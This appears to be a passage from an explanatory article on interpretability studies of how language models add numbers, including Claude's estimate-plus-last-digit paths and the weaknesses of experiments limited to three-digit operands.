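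Many people download 4-bit versions of open models and may get lower scores than the developer did, so published test results should include the precision along with the other settings.

### Whether combined heuristics count as a procedure

In these studies, no single neuron computes exact answers for operands of every size, as a procedure would, but a combination of neurons might.

Claude's two paths, one estimating the sum and the other finding its last digit, work together on short numbers but can't simply be extended to long ones. For two-digit sums, an estimate that is off by less than five and a correct last digit always give the right answer, so the combination is as reliable as column addition. For 20-digit sums, the estimate would still have to be off by less than five, which means getting about 19 digits right. The model would have to find those digits by some method other than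 estimation.

Separate groups for each digit would be closer to a procedure. If the model also passed the right carries between them, it would be doing column addition on all the columns at once. But the swapping experiments found only the part that doesn't involve carries, and the work on carries found that the model estimates them in a way that fails near whole numbers.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small transformer to add six-digit numbers accurately and worked out the full algorithm it had learned. They then copied its weights into a larger model and trained that model mostly on subtraction. The larger model reused the copied parts for both addition and subtraction. None of the studies above of general language models gives such a complete account, from the operands through every carry to the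 answer.

The evidence supports the view that models answer short problems directly by combining many heuristics, or partial rules, which together usually give the correct answer. Most of these experiments stopped at three digits, so they don't show that the models lack a procedure for longer numbers. The numbers from 0 to 300 form only about 90,000 problems per operation, few enough that overlapping rules could cover every case. An experiment limited to those problems can't show whether the method would work on larger numbers.

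The models are also a narrow sample. Apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku, nearly all are open models with 4 to 9 billion weights, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku is far behind the models of late 2026. Some were poor at arithmetic. On Nikankin and colleagues' prompts, GPT-J got only 23% of additions right and Pythia-6.9B 30%, so the study explains how these two models solved the easier problems.

A reasoning model that multiplies two 20-digit numbers may well use the same kind of heuristics for each step, such as 8 × 7 or 56 + 9. But the written working determines which digits it combines and in what order, so the model can follow a procedure overall even if it relies on heuristics for each step. None of these studies looked inside a model while it was writing out its working.
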